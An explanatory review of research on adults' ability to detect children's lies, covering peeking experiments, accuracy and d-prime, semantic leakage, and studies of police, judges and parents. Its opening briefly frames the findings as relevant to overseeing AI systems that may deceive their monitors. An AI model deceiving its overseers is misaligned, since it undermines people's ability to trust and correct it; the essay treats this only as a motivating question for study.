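# How well adults detect children's lies, and what this implies for overseeing AI systems

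## How lie detection is tested and what counts as chance

Research on lie detection measures how well people can tell lies from true statements when they have little evidence beyond the speaker's words and behavior. Psychologists have studied adults' lies this way since the 1940s and children's lies since the 1970s. In the experiments with children, adults usually watch short recordings of children, some lying and some truthful, and decide whether to believe each child. Parents, teachers, police officers and courts make the same kind of decision, sometimes in abuse cases that depend on a child's word. On average, the adults in the experiments do only slightly better than they would by guessing. The results are also relevant to overseeing AI systems, where a person or a second AI system has to notice when a model deceives. The experiments test a judge who is more capable than the speaker,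 and an adult judging a five-year-old is about as clear a case of that as one could find.

### What counts as a lie

*Detecting Deception in Children* (Gongola, 2016), a thesis that pools 45 experiments, defines deception as an intentional act that aims to give someone a belief the speaker knows to be untrue. A lie is the spoken form of deception, a statement that the speaker knows is false and makes so that the listener will believe it. A child who says something false but believes it is mistaken, not lying. For example, the child may remember a black dog as brown, or may report an event that never happened because an interviewer's suggestive questions planted the memory.

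Gongola left out experiments on both kinds of error. A child who believes a false story has nothing to hide, so there is no reason to expect signs of concealment. If an adult believes the child, the adult is wrong about what happened but has not missed a lie. The remaining experiments therefore measure the ability to detect lies, which is narrower than the ability to recognise false testimony.

Young children have trouble distinguishing lies from mistakes. Lyon, Quas and Carrick (2013), in *Right and righteous*, tested 128 children aged three to five and found that they matched the words "truth" and "lie" to true and false statements well, but showed little awareness that "lie" and "mistake" differ in what the speaker knows. Yet children start lying in the preschool years, according to Lee (2013) in *Little Liars*. An experimenter therefore cannot rely on a four-year-old to say whether a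 statement was a lie, and has to set up a situation in which the child's knowledge is beyond doubt.

### Four ways of getting children to lie

The best-known design is the peeking experiment, which psychologists call the temptation resistance paradigm. After some play, the researcher places a toy behind the child's back or under a cover, tells the child not to look, and leaves the room or turns away. The researcher then asks the test question, which *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* gives as "Did you peek?" Some children have not peeked and truthfully say no. Of those who did peek, some admit it and others lie by denying it.

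In the version used in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, the child sits facing away from a table and guesses toys from their sounds, with a prize for three correct answers. The first two are easy (a meow for a toy cat, a woof for a toy dog). Before the third, the experimenter says she has to fetch a storybook, tells the child not to look back, and leaves for a minute while a hidden camera records the child. The third sound is a piece of music unrelated to the toy, so a child who names the toy has very probably looked. Some researchers therefore ask children to guess what the toy was. A child who denies peeking and then names the toy contradicts the lie, a slip known as semantic leakage.

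Older children need a different temptation. In *Verbal Deception From Late Childhood to Middle Adolescence*, Evans and Lee (2011) left participants aged 8 to 16 alone with the answers to a test and asked them not to look, but most of them did.

The main advantage of a peeking experiment is that nobody asks the child to lie, but this also means the experimenter cannot choose who lies. Children who peek and deny it may also differ from children who don't peek in traits such as impulsiveness, and a judge might be responding to those differences rather than to the lie.

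The most common design in Gongola's collection is the invented event, used in 19 of the 45 experiments, compared with 12 for peeking. Children describe an experience such as a museum visit, a magic show or a dog bite. Some of them had the experience, while the others were either told what to say by an adult or asked to make up something plausible and convince the interviewer. These invented accounts are called coached lies, and they are harder for a child to tell than a denial because the child has to supply a story and keep it consistent.

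Five experiments used a procedure designed to resemble an abuse investigation. During a game, an adult may or may not touch the child, for instance on the nose or stomach. An adult then tells the child to lie or tell the truth about the touching in a later interview. The procedure can cover both false accusations and false denials, because researchers can coach a child to report touching that never happened or to deny touching that did.

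In another six, the child sees a parent or researcher break a toy or steal a book and later has to say what happened. The adult may ask the child to cover it up, sometimes offering a toy as a reward, and in some versions asks the child to blame an innocent person. Other children get no instructions and lie of their own accord.

The National Communication Association, a scholarly society in the United States, sets out three conditions for realistic test material: the researchers know for certain what the truth is, the speakers decide for themselves whether to lie, and the speakers have something at stake in being believed. All four designs do well on the first condition, since the experimenter staged the event, filmed it or knows which children took part in it. Peeking studies meet the second, but studies of coached lies don't. All four are weak on the third. A child who lies about peeking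 at a toy risks some embarrassment, far less than a child risks by lying to protect a violent parent.

### What the judges see and what they answer

The judges, most of them university students, watch the recordings one after another and mark each child as lying or truthful. In some experiments they also rate their confidence. They have no polygraph and no checklist for scoring what the child said. Gongola notes that the interviews tended to last less than a minute, that many consisted of a few yes-or-no questions and ran for only seconds, and that they did not show how the child normally talks. This gives the judges little to go on, and a parent or a detective would usually have more.

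The experiments that Gongola collected used recordings of between 2 and 250 children. Having only a few children is a problem. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) point out in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* that some speakers strike most people as honest, and others as shifty, whether or not they are lying. In one of the experiments, 125 adults judged two girls, so the result depends heavily on how those two girls come across, however many adults take part.

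### Accuracy and chance

A judge can call a lie a lie, believe a lie, believe a true statement, or call a true statement a lie. Accuracy is the share of all true and false statements that the judge classifies correctly. It depends on two rates that are worth separating. The lie detection rate is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and the false alarm rate is the share of true statements that the judge calls lies.

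Chance is the accuracy expected from guessing. When half the statements are lies, chance is 50%, whether the judge tosses a coin or always gives the same answer. That figure depends on the even split. If 80 of 100 statements are true, a judge who believes all of them scores 80% without any skill.

A good score can also come from luck. A judge who guesses on 16 statements has about a 23% chance of getting 10 or more right, a score of at least 62.5%. One person's good score is therefore little evidence of skill, so researchers pool many judges and test whether their average is further from 50% than luck would plausibly produce. With enough judgments, an average of 54% can easily pass that test, so judges who score "significantly above chance" may still be too inaccurate to rely on.

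### Separating skill from bias

Another weakness of accuracy is that it mixes the ability to tell lies from truths with a general readiness to believe or disbelieve. Most judges have a truth bias, meaning they call statements true more often than the evidence warrants. This bias raises their accuracy on true statements and lowers it on lies.

Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty, deals with the two separately. It assumes that every statement leaves the judge with some impression of deceptiveness, stronger or weaker, and that the judge answers "lie" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Lies leave a stronger impression on average if the judge has any skill, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

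d′ = z(lie detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal (bell) curve. A proportion of 50% corresponds to 0, 84% to about +1 and 16% to about −1. When d′ is zero, the judge calls lies and truths "lie" equally often and so does not distinguish them. Moving the threshold changes both rates together but does not change d′.

An imaginary judge hears 50 lies and 50 true statements and answers "true" every time. She is right about all the true statements and wrong about all the lies, so her accuracy is 50%. Her lie detection rate and false alarm rate are both zero. Strictly, d′ cannot be calculated from these rates, because z of zero is minus infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of "lie" answers and 1 to each total, which makes both rates 0.5/51, or about 1%. Both z-values are then about −2.33, so d′ = 0. Zloteanu and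 Vuorre warn that such corrections distort d′ somewhat, and that extreme rates occur often when each judge sees only a few statements. They recommend a statistical model that estimates all judges and speakers together and so needs no correction.

A second judge answers "lie" for 30 of the 50 lies and 10 of the 50 true statements, so his lie detection rate is 60% and his false alarm rate is 20%. He classifies 30 lies and 40 truths correctly, an accuracy of 70%. His d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1, which is moderate skill. He also has some truth bias, since he answers "true" 60 times out of 100.

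Now suppose he becomes more reluctant to accuse anyone, but his impressions of the speakers stay the same. If his lie detection rate falls to 30%, the same d′ implies a false alarm rate of about 5%. His accuracy drops to roughly 62%, although he distinguishes lies from truths as well as before.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters in practice. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, compared accuracy and d′ across 207 groups of judges and found a correlation of .988. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 32,776 judgments, also reports a nearly perfect correlation, though the two approaches gave different estimates of bias. Zloteanu and Vuorre still maintain that accuracy and d′ are different quantities. Accuracy seems good enough for comparing average results from experiments with equal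 numbers of lies and truths. It is riskier when one group of judges is more suspicious than another, since the lie detection rate then means little without the false alarm rate.

### How well adults read other adults

The standard benchmark comes from the same review by Bond and DePaulo, which covers 206 documents and 24,483 judges. They excluded speakers under 17, so the review contains no children's lies. They also excluded judges who knew the speaker, were trained as part of the experiment or had technical aids. In the typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements by 16 different speakers, and each statement lasted 52 seconds.

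Average accuracy was 53.98%. Judges correctly classified 61.34% of the true statements and 47.55% of the lies. Fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%, and the best reached 73%. The mean d′ was 0.24, less than a quarter of the invented second judge's.

Judges called about 57% of all statements true, but this trust explains very little of their poor scores. Bond and DePaulo calculate that a d′ of 0.24 allows an accuracy of at most 54.79%, which a judge reaches by being equally accurate on lies and truths. Judges in the samples that gave this d′ averaged 54.45%. Less trusting judges would have caught more lies but made nearly as many extra false accusations.

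Outside the laboratory, far fewer than half of statements may be lies, which would make an accusation even less reliable. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, a judge performing at the average rates would correctly identify about 48 of them but also mistake about 348 true statements for lies, so only about 12% of the accusations would be right.

### Why children should be easier

There are good reasons to expect better results with children. A liar has to keep the truth in mind while suppressing it, say something else and remember what they said, and young children have less working memory for this. Gongola notes that their lies may contain inconsistencies and that verbal and nonverbal signs of deception are common at young ages. Children get better at controlling these signs as they grow. Adults know more, reason better and were once children themselves, so they ought to notice. We should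 expect this most for lies that require invention. Answering "no" to a yes-or-no question requires hardly any invention, and even quite young children can keep up a simple denial.

If the expectation is right, adults who judge children should score above 54%, with a d′ above 0.24, and should do best with the youngest. A higher lie detection rate alone would not confirm it, because adults may be quicker to suspect a child than another adult, and would then also call more truthful children liars.

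## Young children who deny having peeked at a toy

The oldest experiment in Gongola's collection involves one of the simplest lies a child can tell, a false "no" to a yes-or-no question. In 1989, Lewis, Stanger and Sullivan ran the peeking experiment with three-year-olds, and most of those who had peeked either denied it or would not answer.

Lewis (2015) reports in *Origins of Lying* that only four of the 33 children, who were between two and a half and three years old, went the full five minutes without peeking. Of the 29 who peeked, 38% admitted it, 38% denied it and 24% gave no answer. Lewis adds the last two groups together and concludes that 62% deceived in some way. That figure seems too high, because a child who stays silent has not made a false statement and may just be shy. In the strict sense, only the 11 children who denied peeking lied.

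### What a denial shows

Lewis and colleagues compared the facial and bodily activity of the children who lied with that of the children who told the truth and found nothing that distinguished them. Lewis takes this to mean that children of this age already lie fairly successfully. The sample is very small for that conclusion, because a difference between 11 liars and 11 confessors would have to be large to be detected. Comparing liars with confessors also misses the judge's main difficulty, which is telling a false "no" from a true one. A child who confesses gives a judge no lie to detect, and only four of these children could have truthfully said no. Gongola lists 60 adult judges for the experiment, who must have had few cues to work with.

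Talwar and Lee (2002) tested a larger group of 101 children aged three to seven. Most peeked. About half of the three-year-olds who peeked confessed, while most of the older ones lied. The judges, 156 adults according to Gongola, watched video clips of the children's answers and could not tell the liars from the others by their expressions and movements.

Children's facial expressions also revealed little when they told polite lies. Lewis describes an experiment by Kang Lee's group in which a researcher with a red mark on her nose asked a child whether she looked all right for a photograph. After she left, a second researcher asked the child whether she had really looked okay. Of 98 children aged three to seven, 89% said that she had. The other 11% told the truth, and their facial expressions were much the same as the liars'. That is only about 11 truthful children, but the experiment tested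 a lie with a different motive from denying having peeked.

An adult who can't tell a lying child from a truthful one could still judge denials fairly accurately by knowing how often children peek and lie. Victoria Talwar, a psychologist at McGill University, told Trum for an article about her research that 82% of children look within ten seconds of being left alone, and that 74% of those who peek lie about it. Out of 100 children, then, about 61 would peek and deny it, and 18 would truthfully deny it. Someone who disbelieved every denial would be right about 77% of the time, but would wrongly accuse all 18 children who had done as they were told.

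### One more question

After the children in Talwar and Lee's experiment denied peeking, the researcher asked them what they thought the toy was, and many of them named it. Adults could not tell from video which children were lying, but those who had the children's answers to this question could identify most of the liars.

In Trum's article, Talwar gives an example of how this semantic leakage builds up. She asks a child whether they looked at the toy, and the child says no. This answer is almost no evidence of whether the child peeked, because a child who had obeyed would also say no.

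She then asks what the child thinks the toy is, and the child answers, "A red doggie!" A child who had not looked might well guess a dog, since toy dogs are common, but would be much less likely to get the colour right as well. The answer is therefore strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the child peeked. When she asks why it would be a red doggie, the child says, "Because I saw it!", probably without realising that this admits to peeking.

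The adult in this exchange needs no special skill at reading children, because she knows what is behind the chair and what an obedient child could know about it. She has also asked a question that a liar and an obedient child are likely to answer differently. If she asks "Did you peek?", both children say no, and a judge has to look for some difference in how they say it.

The extra question is less useful the more often truthful children name the toy by luck. The unrelated music helps keep lucky guesses rare, and so does using an unusual toy instead of a teddy bear, which a child might guess without peeking.

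### Two- and three-year-olds

Evans and Lee tried the experiment on even younger children in *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children* (2013). They tested 41 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds, according to CTV News' *Kids learn to lie as young as two, study finds*. According to Secular Frontier's *Why be Skeptical?* (2014), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, the experimenter stayed in the room because the children were so young, and rummaged in a bin for a minute with her back turned. Of the 65 children, 52 peeked. When the experimenter closed the bin loudly and stood up, 45 of the 52 turned back to face the front, which suggests that they knew they had broken a rule.

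Of the 52 children, 21 lied when asked whether they had peeked. Only about a quarter of the two-year-olds who peeked denied it, but nine of the ten oldest peekers, aged 43 to 48 months, did. Ten children is a small sample, though a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The experimenter then asked the children what they thought the toy was. Of the 21 liars, 16 (76%) said it was a teddy bear, three said they did not know, and two would not answer. Lee told CTV News that these children "are not yet good lie-tellers."

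The youngest of these children may not have been lying at all. *It takes one to know one*, by Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, describes a model by Talwar and Lee in which children around the age of two tell "primary lies", denials of wrongdoing that are not intended to deceive the listener. On one interpretation, the child's "no" means something like "I wish I had not peeked." Polak and Harris (1999) allowed some children to touch a toy and forbade others to. The children who had permission all admitted touching it, while most of the three- and five-year-olds in the forbidden group denied it. This is some evidence that the denials do not come from forgetting, or from a habit of answering "no" to adults. It is weaker evidence against the wish interpretation, because children who had permission had no reason to wish they had not touched the toy.

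A child who says "no" out of regret has no reason to hide what the toy was, and will readily name it when asked. Some of the 76% of toddlers who named the toy may therefore not have been trying to deceive anyone. Most three- and four-year-olds who deny peeking still name the toy, but the case for calling their denials lies is stronger, because they also try to look honest while denying what they did.

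### How children learn to keep the secret

Children give themselves away less often once they reach school age. In an experiment summarised by PsyPost, a psychology news site, a follow-up question exposed many of the lies. Among the children who lied, around 80% of three- and four-year-olds gave themselves away in their answer, compared with around 70% of five-year-olds and 50% of six- and seven-year-olds.

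Suppose a judge calls every child who names the toy a liar and believes the rest. Suppose also that half the children who deny peeking are lying, and that 5% of the truthful ones name the toy by luck (an assumed rate, not a measured one). With three- and four-year-olds, the judge would catch 80% of the lies and wrongly accuse 5% of the truthful children, for an accuracy of 87.5% and a d′ of about 2.5. With six- and seven-year-olds, the judge would catch 50% of the lies, and accuracy would fall to 72.5% and d′ to about 1.6. Even the second result is far better than the accuracy of 54% and the d′ of 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for adults judging other adults. If the toy were so common that 20% of truthful children guessed it, accuracy would be 80% with the younger group and 65% with the older one.

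The rule also becomes less reassuring as children get older. Not naming the toy gives an adult some reason to trust a child, but about one in six of the three- and four-year-olds who don't name it are lying, and this rises to about one in three among the six- and seven-year-olds.

Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) left children aged 6 to 11 alone with the answer to a test question and told them not to look. Half of them looked, and almost all of those denied it. The researchers then asked two more questions designed to trap anyone who had seen the answer. Older children were better at keeping their answers to these questions consistent with their denial. *Truthful but Misleading*, a study of how Chinese children lie, notes that peeking in this age range became less common with age while lying did not become more common. Nearly all the children who peeked were already willing to lie about it,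 so the improvement with age was in how well they maintained the lie.

Children take a long time to learn to say "I don't know" after peeking because they have to answer as if they had not seen the toy. To do this, they must reason about what the experimenter thinks they know. Psychologists call this ability second-order theory of mind. Yeter and colleagues say it emerges between the ages of five and nine, and cite Talwar, Gordon and Lee for the finding that children who have it are better at maintaining a lie over several questions.

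One test of this ability uses a story about a brother and sister. Kevin puts his chocolate in a drawer. His sister Marieke moves it to the toy box, and Kevin sees her do it through the window, but she doesn't notice him. The researcher asks where Marieke thinks Kevin will look for his chocolate. The right answer is the drawer, and a child who gives this answer has distinguished where Kevin will look from where Marieke expects him to look. A child in the peeking experiment faces a similar but harder puzzle, because they have to solve it immediately and about themselves.

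Self-control also plays a part. As Jarrett (2013) describes in *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three*, Evans and Lee gave their two- and three-year-olds a simplified Stroop test, in which the children had to point to small pictures of fruit and ignore larger ones. Those who did well were more likely to lie. This fits with Lewis's report that, among children who peeked, those who told the truth had IQ scores more than ten points lower than those who lied. Children who lie seem, on average, to be more capable, so those who confess are often the ones who would have been easier to catch if they had lied.

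A child can get through the second question by feigning ignorance, guessing the wrong toy on purpose, or naming the right one and explaining it away. Older children become quite good at such explanations, and a plausible one makes the right answer look like a lucky guess again. The improvement with age may also have a limit. *Truthful but Misleading* reports that Evans and Lee's earlier experiment with 8- to 16-year-olds found no significant age difference in how well the liars hid what they should not have known. However, the three age groups had between 33 and 41 members each, and not all of them peeked and lied, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

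Besides age, the threat of punishment may affect how well children lie. Talwar and Lee compared pupils at two West African schools, one where teachers slapped and spanked children and one where they used milder punishments such as time-outs. Trum reports that pupils at the harsh school lied often and well, while many at the other school did not lie, and those who did were generally not very sophisticated. The families who chose the two schools may have differed in other ways, so punishment may not fully explain the difference. Still, the comparison is some evidence that children give away their lies less when they have more to lose, and children in the usual peeking experiment have very little to lose.

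The game itself may also encourage leakage. Lee suggested to CTV News that some of the toddlers wanted to get the answer right to please the adult. Naming the toy wins the game, and in some versions it also earns a prize. A child asked about a broken vase gets no such reward for a revealing answer. I would therefore expect somewhat higher leakage rates in these games than among children who are only trying to maintain a lie.

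### Who can use the evidence

Ordinary adults can detect lies when the evidence is in the words. In *Semantic Leakage Enables Lie Detection*, 125 adults judged suspects' statements in a detective game and detected 89% of the lies. The speakers were fictional suspects rather than children, and the researchers had put a leak into the wording of every lie, whereas real lies do not always contain one.

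Children can also catch a liar who reveals knowledge he shouldn't have. Yeter and colleagues told 128 Dutch-speaking children aged 4 to 14 a story about a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her two sons who put something there. Peter says he did not put anything in her bed. Tom says he did not put an apple in her bed. The mother never mentioned an apple, so Tom's denial shows that he knew what was there. Overall, 73% of the children picked Tom and could explain why, including almost all the 12-year-olds. The study used only one story, but lucky guessing is unlikely to explain the result because the children had to explain their answers.

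A seven-year-old who spots Tom's mistake is thus better placed to detect a lie than an adult watching a silent face or hearing a bare "no". But this only works when the liar makes a mistake. If half of the six- and seven-year-olds who lie say they don't know what the toy is, an adult who notices every mistake will still miss that half, unless she can think of another question.

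## Police and customs officers

Police and customs officers spend much of their working time questioning people and deciding whether to believe them. A traveller who falsely tells a customs officer that he has nothing to declare is lying in much the same way as a child who falsely denies having peeked, since each can lie with a single word. If practice makes people better at detecting such lies, officers should do better than university students.

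Leach, Talwar and colleagues (2004), in *"Intuitive" Lie Detection of Children's Deception by Law Enforcement Officials*, ran four experiments on how well adults detect children's lies. The adults watched recordings of children answering questions after a peeking experiment, so the children had decided for themselves whether to lie. The numbers of children and judges below come from Gongola.

| Experiment | Condition | Children | Judges | Result |
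|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain questioning | 80 | 105 | No group could tell liars from truth-tellers |
| 2 | Children first discussed the morality of lying | 30 | 103 | Accuracy was higher |
| 3 | Children first promised to tell the truth | 39 | 126 | Accuracy was higher |
| 4 | Judges saw more of the children | 81 | 100 | Accuracy did not improve |

### Plain questioning

In Experiment 1, police officers, customs officers and students all failed to tell the liars from the truth-tellers. The recordings included 80 children, so a few unusually convincing liars are unlikely to explain the result. The comparison between the groups is less precise, because there were only 105 judges across all three. The experiment could easily have missed a lead of two or three points for the officers, though it was less likely to miss one large enough to matter in an investigation. Professionals do score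 slightly higher than laypeople when Gongola pools all the experiments.

Officers may have more of an advantage when a child makes a false report than when the child falsely denies something, because a report gives an experienced questioner more to examine. In another experiment, police officers and laypeople from the eastern United States judged interviews with three- and five-year-olds. Both groups believed false denials too readily, but the officers did better relative to the laypeople on false reports than on denials.

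### After a moral discussion or a promise

Leach and colleagues then had children aged 3 to 11 either discuss the morality of lying or promise to tell the truth before the questioning. Canadian courts put child witnesses through similar steps at the time. Talwar, Lee and colleagues had already studied both steps, with those court examinations in mind, in *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and Its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors* (2002).

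Adults detected the children's lies better after either step. In *Deceit and facial expression in children*, Gadea, Aliño and colleagues (2015) describe the improvement as enough to bring detection above chance. Accuracy can be above chance and still be low, as it was for the adults in Bond and DePaulo's review, at 54%.

The judges did not see the discussions or hear the promises, so talk of honesty could not have made them more attentive or suspicious. The improvement must have come from something about the children in the recordings.

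One plausible explanation is that a child who has just talked about why lying is wrong, or has just promised to tell the truth, feels worse about lying and shows it. Gadea and colleagues provide some indirect support. They used software to measure the emotion in children's faces and found that adults recognised lies more easily when the child looked emotional than when the child's face was neutral. But they had recordings of only four girls, and the finding covers only lies, not true statements. An adult who takes any sign of emotion as guilt will catch more emotional liars but will also accuse more truthful children who are upset. The explanation therefore works only if the discussion or promise makes liars look more uncomfortable without doing the same to truthful children.

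Another possibility is that Experiments 2 and 3 happened to include children who were easier to read. The recordings in Experiment 2 showed 30 children. If half of them lied, and three of the 15 liars gave themselves away to every judge instead of being caught half the time, the lie detection rate would be about 10 percentage points higher. Accuracy would rise by about 5 points even if the moral discussion had no effect. Having more than 100 judges does not solve this problem. A promise might also change which children go on to lie, so that the remaining liars differ from those in Experiment 1.

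Accuracy improved in two separate experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the comparison with Experiment 1 is between different sets of children. The evidence for the discomfort explanation would be much stronger if the same adults had judged children randomly assigned to promise or not to promise.

### Judges in a mock courtroom

In *Judicial Assessment of the Credibility of Child Witnesses*, Bala, Ramakrishnan and colleagues report another test of whether a promise makes lies easy to detect. Between 2001 and 2003, they showed recordings of three girls aged four and five to people attending professional courses across Canada, including 39 judges, 39 child protection workers and 42 law students.

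The girls gave evidence in a psychology laboratory decorated as a courtroom, with graduate students dressed as the lawyers and the judge. The judge asked each girl about truth and lies and had her promise to tell the truth. One girl then described a real hospital visit, and another a real wedding. The third told a story she had prepared with her mother about going skiing, which she had never done. This time the viewers saw the judge's questions and the girls' promises as well as the testimony.

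The court judges were right 56% of the time, the child protection workers 54% and the law students 44%. Bala and colleagues describe the professionals as slightly above chance, but even that may overstate their accuracy. The 39 judges made 117 judgments, and a group that was guessing would score 56% or better on that many about one time in ten. Anyone who believed all three girls would have scored 67%.

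Bala and colleagues found that the law students did significantly worse than the professionals, and suggest that training and experience may help. But the professionals may have been more willing to believe children. Two of the three girls were truthful, so a more trusting group would score higher even if it had no skill. A group that believed two thirds of all statements at random would average 56%, which was the judges' score, and a group that believed one third would average 44%, which was the students' score.

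A single girl also had a large effect on the students' score. Of the students, 59% believed the girl who had been to hospital, but only 22% believed the one who had been to the wedding. About half recognised the skiing story as false, so they believed the liar more often than the truthful girl who had been to the wedding, probably because of how that girl came across. The experiment included only one liar, so it can't show how well these groups detect children's lies in general.

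The results suggest that a promise to tell the truth is not enough to make a lie obvious. They are weaker evidence on whether a promise makes lies slightly easier to detect, because a girl who has rehearsed a story with her mother may feel no guilt about telling it. She has an adult's approval, unlike a child who has broken an adult's rule by peeking at a toy.

The same team surveyed 38 Canadian judges, who estimated on average that 11% of witnesses aged two to five lie in court, compared with 32% of adult witnesses. Only 10% to 20% of the judges who received the questionnaire seem to have returned it, so these estimates may not be typical. A judge who thinks young children rarely lie in court has a reason to believe most of them before hearing them, but this belief does not help the judge recognise the ones who lie.

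### More time with the child

A stranger does not know how a child normally speaks and moves, and so has trouble telling whether she is behaving unusually. Bala and colleagues mention this as one reason judging witnesses by their manner is unreliable. If it were the main reason, people should do better after seeing more of the child.

In Experiment 4, Leach and colleagues gave adults this additional exposure, and it made no difference to their accuracy. Gongola does not list professionals among the judges in that experiment, so an experienced officer might have made better use of the extra time. The mock courtroom gives some reason to doubt this, because each recording lasted six to ten minutes, far longer than the answers in most experiments with children, and the court judges still did poorly. More footage helps only if it contains something that differs between liars and truth-tellers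 and the viewer knows what to look for.

### Confidence without accuracy

The customs officers were more certain of their judgments than the other groups but no more accurate. The link between confidence and accuracy is very weak across all the experiments that measured it, so a confident officer's opinion deserves hardly more weight than a hesitant one's.

The kind of feedback officers get may explain their confidence. Bala and colleagues point out that police often catch a lie because it contradicts something they already know. A witness who denies touching an object that has his fingerprints on it is obviously lying, but without the fingerprints the officer might have believed him. After many such cases, an officer may come to think she can recognise liars by listening to them. She is less likely to find out about her mistakes. A customs officer who finds drugs in a suitcase learns that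 his suspicion was right, but if he lets a smuggler through, he will probably never hear about it.

Research on adults' lies shows the same pattern. In Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, students and police investigators judged ten prison inmates' confessions, half of them true and half invented for the study. The students were generally more accurate, while the investigators were more confident and more inclined to judge the inmates guilty. Experienced officers are also more confident than new ones, according to *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*.

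Experience may also make officers more suspicious. *Examining police officers' response bias in judging veracity* (2017) reports that experienced officers judged more statements to be lies than non-officers did. An officer who does the same when interviewing children will catch more lies but also wrongly accuse more truthful children.

### Are some people consistently better?

A group average near 50% could hide a few people who are very good at detecting lies. Leach and colleagues looked for such people in *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), in which university students judged recordings in two sessions a week apart. As a group, the students had difficulty with every kind of lie. But when they judged children's yes-or-no answers about a transgression, individual students performed very consistently from one week to the next.

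If the average is about 50% and some students reliably score 60%, others must reliably score below 50%. Guessing does not produce reliably low scores, because luck changes from one session to the next. Someone who is consistently wrong must be responding to a real difference between the liars and the truth-tellers but misinterpreting it. She might take looking away as a sign of lying when truthful children look away more. In that case the recordings contain useful cues, and the average is poor partly because people disagree about what the cues mean.

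Stable scores do not always indicate skill, though. A student who sees the same children twice will probably form the same impressions of them, so even a lucky score will tend to repeat. The second session needs different children to measure skill. It also needs an even split of lies and truths, or the scores will partly reflect how suspicious each student is.

The samples were also small. Gongola lists 51 judges for one of the two experiments with these yes-or-no answers and 15 for the other. With 15 judges, even a strong measured correlation of 0.7 between the two sessions would be consistent with a true correlation from about 0.3 to 0.9.

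People's accuracy was less consistent when they judged adults. When students rated adults' true and invented accounts, *The reliability of lie detection performance* found no significant correlation between their performance on different sets of recordings. Further experiments did not show that the contrast was due to the speakers' age, the type of interview or the way the researchers had produced the lies. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, which also used adult speakers, found that people's skill at detecting lies could not be measured reliably, but that speakers differed reliably in how easy they were to read and how believable they seemed. Nobody has explained why children should be different, so the evidence that some people have a lasting talent for detecting children's lies is suggestive at best.

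Some selected or specially trained groups may still do better. Ekman and O'Sullivan (1991) found that members of the US Secret Service were 64% accurate at judging whether adults were lying, compared with 56% for police officers and 53% for students. A police force looking for its own experts would need a long test. If 100 officers with no skill each judged 40 recordings, half of them lies, about 13 would score 60% or higher by luck. Retesting those 13 on recordings of different children would eliminate most of them.

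### When officers can ask questions and check the answers

An officer could fairly object that none of this resembles police work. Officers usually question people themselves, can return to an answer that seems odd, and have other evidence to compare it with. Little was also at stake for the girls or for the people watching them. Similarly, Bala and colleagues warn against concluding from their experiment that judges do only slightly better than chance in real cases, because a judge in court hears cross-examination and sees the rest of the evidence.

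There is some evidence that officers do better with real cases. In *Detecting True Lies*, Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) showed 99 police officers recordings of real police interviews with suspects, and the officers were more accurate than people usually are in lie-detection experiments. Psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan also found that experienced officers identified high-stakes lies by real suspects far more often than low-stakes lies by students, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*. It is unclear how far this applies to children. A suspect with a lot to lose may be under much more strain than a five-year-old who has peeked at a toy, though perhaps no more than a child protecting a violent parent.

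Officers who catch a lie by using other evidence may also credit their ability to read faces, which is a different skill. According to Science News, Bond and DePaulo think that people outside the laboratory infer deception from many kinds of information and may take days or weeks to do so. The fingerprints in Bala and colleagues' example work in the same way as the question about the hidden toy, and neither requires skill at reading faces.

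The officers Leach and colleagues tested could not ask that extra question, so the results do not show how well officers investigate. They do apply to an officer who has only a child's denial and a feeling about whether it is true, as can easily happen in abuse cases, which often have no other witness and no physical evidence. Experience has probably made that officer more confident in such judgments, but there is little sign that it has made them more accurate.

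## Parents, teachers and others who know children

The officers in those experiments had never met the children they judged. A parent has known one child for years and might notice when that child answers a question unusually. Teachers and social workers have dealt with many children and might recognise what children do when they have something to hide.

### Parents and their own children

Evans, Bender and Lee (2016), in *Can parents detect 8- to 16-year-olds’ lies?*, compared parents who judged their own children with two other groups. Researchers had left children aged 8 to 16 alone with the answers to a test, then recorded them being asked whether they had peeked. Hayward (2016), in *Study: Parents worse at telling if their own children are lying*, reports that of 108 children, 50 truthfully denied peeking, 49 falsely denied it and nine admitted it. Evans and colleagues left out the nine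 confessions, so the adults saw only denials, about half of them lies.

| Judges | Number | Recordings each | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents judging their own child | 80 | 1 | 54% |
| Parents judging other people's children | 72 | 46 | 51% |
| Students without children | 79 | 46 | 51% |

The accuracy figures come from *Brock research shows parents struggle to detect their children’s lies*, an article from Brock University, where Evans works. None of the groups did significantly better than chance.

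The parents judging their own children differed from the other groups mainly in being more trusting. They believed about 92% of the denials, so they were right about 93% of the truthful children but only 8% of the liars. With 80 parents judging one child each, these percentages can only mean that parents believed 40 of 43 truthful children and caught 3 of 37 liars. They would have been right just as often, 43 times out of 80 (54%), if they had all believed their children. Their small lead over the other groups is therefore not evidence of insight into their children.

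The other two groups also leaned towards belief, but much less. According to Hayward, they misjudged true and false denials about equally often, so they caught far more lies than the children's own parents did but also wrongly accused far more truthful children.

The parents may still have had some skill at detecting lies that was hidden by their tendency to believe their children. Their estimated d′ was below 0.1, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.9, because only six parents disbelieved their child (three rightly and three wrongly).

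Evans and colleagues found that the parents' confidence did not predict their accuracy. This gives no support to the idea that parents notice their children's lies but decide to believe them anyway. Almost all the parents answered "true", and if some had done so despite sensing a lie, those who were wrong should have been less confident than those who were right. This is a weak test, though, with only 80 judgments.

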